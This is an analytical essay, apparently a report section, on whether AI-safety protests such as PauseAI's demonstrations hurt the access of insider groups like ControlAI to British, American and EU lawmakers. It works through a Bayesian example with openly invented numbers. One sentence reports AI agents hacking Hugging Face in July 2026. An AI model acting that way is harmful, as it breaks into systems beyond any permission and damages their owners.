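The most detailed account of an insider group's access during a period of growing protest comes from Britain. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, Leticia García Martínez describes her work for ControlAI from September 2024 to February 2026. She held more than 150 meetings, 140 of them first briefings. Parliamentarians attended 126 of the first briefings, and the other 14 were with staff alone. Members of the House of Commons made up 42 per cent of the total, the House of Lords 35 per cent, and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures most of the rest.

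ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament when it started. It asked each politician to support a public statement that mentioned the risk of extinction and called for binding regulation of the most powerful AI. Staffers and MPs who saw an early version said nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". The first ten or so supporters were hard to find. After 40 or 50 had signed, meetings became easier to get, because supporters introduced their colleagues and constituents were writing to their MPs. By February 2026, more than 100 had signed.

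During those 17 months, PauseAI held its protest outside Google DeepMind, Michaël Trazzi went on hunger strike there, and OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. García Martínez was well placed to notice if any of this had made British politicians wary of people who talk about extinction, but she reports that her work was getting easier. She attributes the change to ControlAI's persistence, deepfakes and other visible harms, and the speed of AI development. She does not mention protest as a help or a hindrance.

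Her account is limited as evidence because she was describing her own campaign, and she counts the meetings she held but not the requests that politicians refused. Most of the period she describes also came before the London march of late February 2026, the largest protest to date. But that march had not driven ControlAI's allies away. Five months later, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the Lords, was leading a push for such recognition through ControlAI.

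ControlAI says it has also briefed the prime minister's office, as well as more than 150 parliamentarians. García Martínez (2025), in *What we learned from briefing 70 lawmakers on the threat*, wrote that the Labour government was more interested in economic growth than in loss of control over AI, but she considered this "different from a backlash". She pointed out that Labour had promised during the 2024 election campaign to put the AI Safety Institute, which the Conservatives had created, on a statutory footing.

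On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham went further than his predecessors and called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He said he was doing this because AI might soon improve itself without human direction. The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), says Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek an agreement on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wanted international principles to come before a British AI bill. He shared the worry of ControlAI's supporters but had not yet delivered the binding regulation they had asked for.

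### PauseAI's letter to Google DeepMind

British politicians also dealt directly with the protesters. In late August 2025, about two months after the demonstration outside Google DeepMind's London office, PauseAI UK published an open letter to the company's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reported that 60 lawmakers had signed it. *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (PauseAI UK, 2025) now lists 63.

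The letter accused Google of breaking promises made at the 2024 Seoul summit. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a safety report, published only a thin one a month later, and would not confirm whether government bodies had taken part in testing. The letter asked the company to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, give a timetable for future safety reports, and name each model's outside testers.

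PauseAI's volunteers found signatories for the group's letter by emailing their own representatives. The signatories include Lord Browne, a former defence secretary; Baroness Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland; and George Freeman, a former Conservative science minister. They were willing to sign a letter from an organisation that protests outside offices and is named after its main demand.

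The list is weaker evidence of influence over the government. Only 14 of the 63 sat in the House of Commons, which has 650 seats. Eight of the 14 belonged to the Greens or the Welsh nationalist party Plaid Cymru, which had four MPs each, and three were Labour MPs. Another 22 sat in the Lords, including two bishops, and 27 sat in the devolved legislatures, which do not control national AI policy.

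The letter also asked for much less than a pause. It quoted estimates of a 10 per cent or greater chance of extinction, but a politician could sign it simply because she thought companies should keep their promises. The signatures show that some politicians were still willing to associate with PauseAI after it protested, but they are little evidence of how many would have backed its main demand. They also don't show whether the protest helped. PauseAI presents them as a result of the campaign that began with the demonstration, but some signatories may have known nothing about the demonstration.

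Few of the lawmakers who signed PauseAI's letter are likely to have avoided research institutes because of its protests. The letter is the strongest British evidence that the protests did not damage insider groups' standing, but it covers only the politicians who agreed to sign, since those who found PauseAI distasteful would have ignored the email.

### Testimony from Washington and Brussels

No legislator, aide or insider group in the United States, Britain or the EU appears to have said publicly that a protest led to a cancelled meeting or a withdrawn invitation. American accounts of lost or limited access give other reasons.

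The Center for AI Policy, an insider group that lobbied Congress for strong safety laws, closed in 2025. Its director, Jason Green-Lowe, had warned that the group would have to shut down within 30 days because its usual donors would not fund it, and that closing would damage its relationships with Congress. He was asking for money, so he had reason to stress how valuable those relationships were. But the group still had access to Congress when he gave the warning, and it was about to lose that access because it lacked funding, not because officials had cut it off.

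García Martínez quotes later posts in which Green-Lowe, writing as Mass_Driver, described his meetings with congressional offices in late 2024 and early 2025. Several offices were surprised to learn that whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. One member of Congress did not know that even experts cannot easily interpret what happens inside a language model. These officials were willing to meet a safety advocate but knew very little, which supports Gabriel Alfour's view that ignorance was a bigger obstacle than a bad reputation.

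Leicht reports that senior officials dismissed input linked to the field's major donors. This is the closest thing to testimony that insider groups lost standing in Washington, but it concerns funding rather than protests. In Brussels, a Green politician told PauseAI that she needed more public support. She is the only official there on record as linking outside pressure to her own freedom to act. She is also just one of the parliament's 720 members, and the EU evidence is otherwise too thin to support a conclusion either way.

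In March 2026 two insider groups, the Future of Life Institute and ControlAI, endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) alongside PauseAI. So did the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. None of these other groups seems to have thought that appearing with PauseAI would harm them much.

The Center for AI Safety went further that autumn by launching Team Human, a public movement for an international agreement to slow AI down, which it announced in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* says that it has the backing of online creators with more than 300 million combined subscribers, and that the Center will deliver the petition signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. An insider group would be unlikely to start more public campaigning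 if it had seen officials react badly to it. However, the Center may have misjudged the officials, and a petition is much less confrontational than a blockade. The campaign will also make future evidence harder to interpret, because the same organisation now briefs lawmakers and rallies the public.

### Other causes in the same years

Any fall in the insiders' access in 2025 would have coincided with both the hunger strikes and a new president. Trump rescinded Biden's AI executive order on his first day in office. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported that the US AI Safety Institute was to become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which dropped "safety" from the name. If a researcher lost contact with people at the old institute, the change of administration could explain it without the protests.

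The collapse of FTX is another possible cause of any loss of access. It happened in November 2022, six months before PauseAI's first public action, but Sam Bankman-Fried's trial and sentencing kept it in the news until the spring of 2024. An aide who avoided EA-funded groups during that time may have been thinking of him rather than the protests.

Companies were also working hard to change politicians' minds. By the spring of 2024, Representative Jay Obernolte had spent months talking to IBM and its allies. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* reports that he called licences for frontier AI "the wrong path" and said more of his colleagues were openly questioning whether advanced models were so dangerous. PauseAI had barely appeared in Washington by then. Green-Lowe counted 299 federal lobbyists working for Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon in 2024, far more than the number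 of people at most of the protests.

The AI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 made warnings about loss of control seem much less far-fetched, which probably helped the insiders' cause more than any briefing did. The insiders' gains in 2026 therefore don't prove that the protests were harmless, because the insiders might have gained even more without them.

A better test would compare similar insider groups in the same country and year, some with ties to protesters and some without. If protest did damage, the groups with ties should have lost more access or influence. The Future of Life Institute, which funds PauseAI, has the clearest financial tie to street protest. Even so, ControlAI reports that the institute's Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre were invited as witnesses to a series of hearings on AI risk in the Canadian Parliament, which ControlAI says resulted from its own work.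 The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress, shut down. Two groups are far too few for a proper comparison, and a committee may invite a witness because his views are striking rather than because it trusts him.

### How much silence is worth

Most of the evidence about critics is what they left unsaid. None of the senior officials who attacked the AI safety movement in September 2026 clearly cited a march or a blockade. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely they were to leave the protests unmentioned even if the protests had influenced them.

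The following numbers are invented to show the reasoning. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that protest damaged the insiders. She expects 40 per cent of a hostile official's attacks to omit protest if it did damage them, and 90 per cent if it did not. She then reads one attack that omits protest.

- Damage and an omission: 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20
- No damage and an omission: 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45
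- Chance of damage, given the omission: 0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.45) = about 31 per cent

One omission therefore lowers her estimate from 50 per cent to about 31. This is a real change, but damage is still quite possible.

The calculation should not be repeated for every attack, because the speakers in September were not independent. They belonged to one administration or its circle and were responding to the same news, and allies often borrow each other's lines, as David Sacks had done before. If one person decided that the enemy was effective altruism and four colleagues repeated it, only one person chose to leave protest out, and the estimate should stay near 31 per cent. If the five speakers amounted to two independent sources, it would be about 16 per cent. It would fall below 2 per cent, which would nearly settle the matter, only if all five omissions were independent.

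The 40 per cent may also be too low, because an official who privately finds protesters embarrassing may prefer not to attack them in public. If such an official would leave protest out 85 per cent of the time even when damage had occurred, one omission would lower the estimated probability of damage only from 50 per cent to about 49.

Officials' private coolness toward a group is even harder to detect. An office can say its schedule is full, send a junior aide to a meeting, or leave a think tank off a hearing's witness list. The group may never learn why, and if it suspects the reason, it may not want its donors to know that officials are avoiding it. Some insiders have a motive to report a snub, because they have argued for years that protest is dangerous and one documented case would support them. Leicht had this motive and good contacts in Washington, so his silence is better evidence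 that no snub occurred than an official's silence would be. Still, an aide who cancelled a meeting may never have told anyone the real reason.
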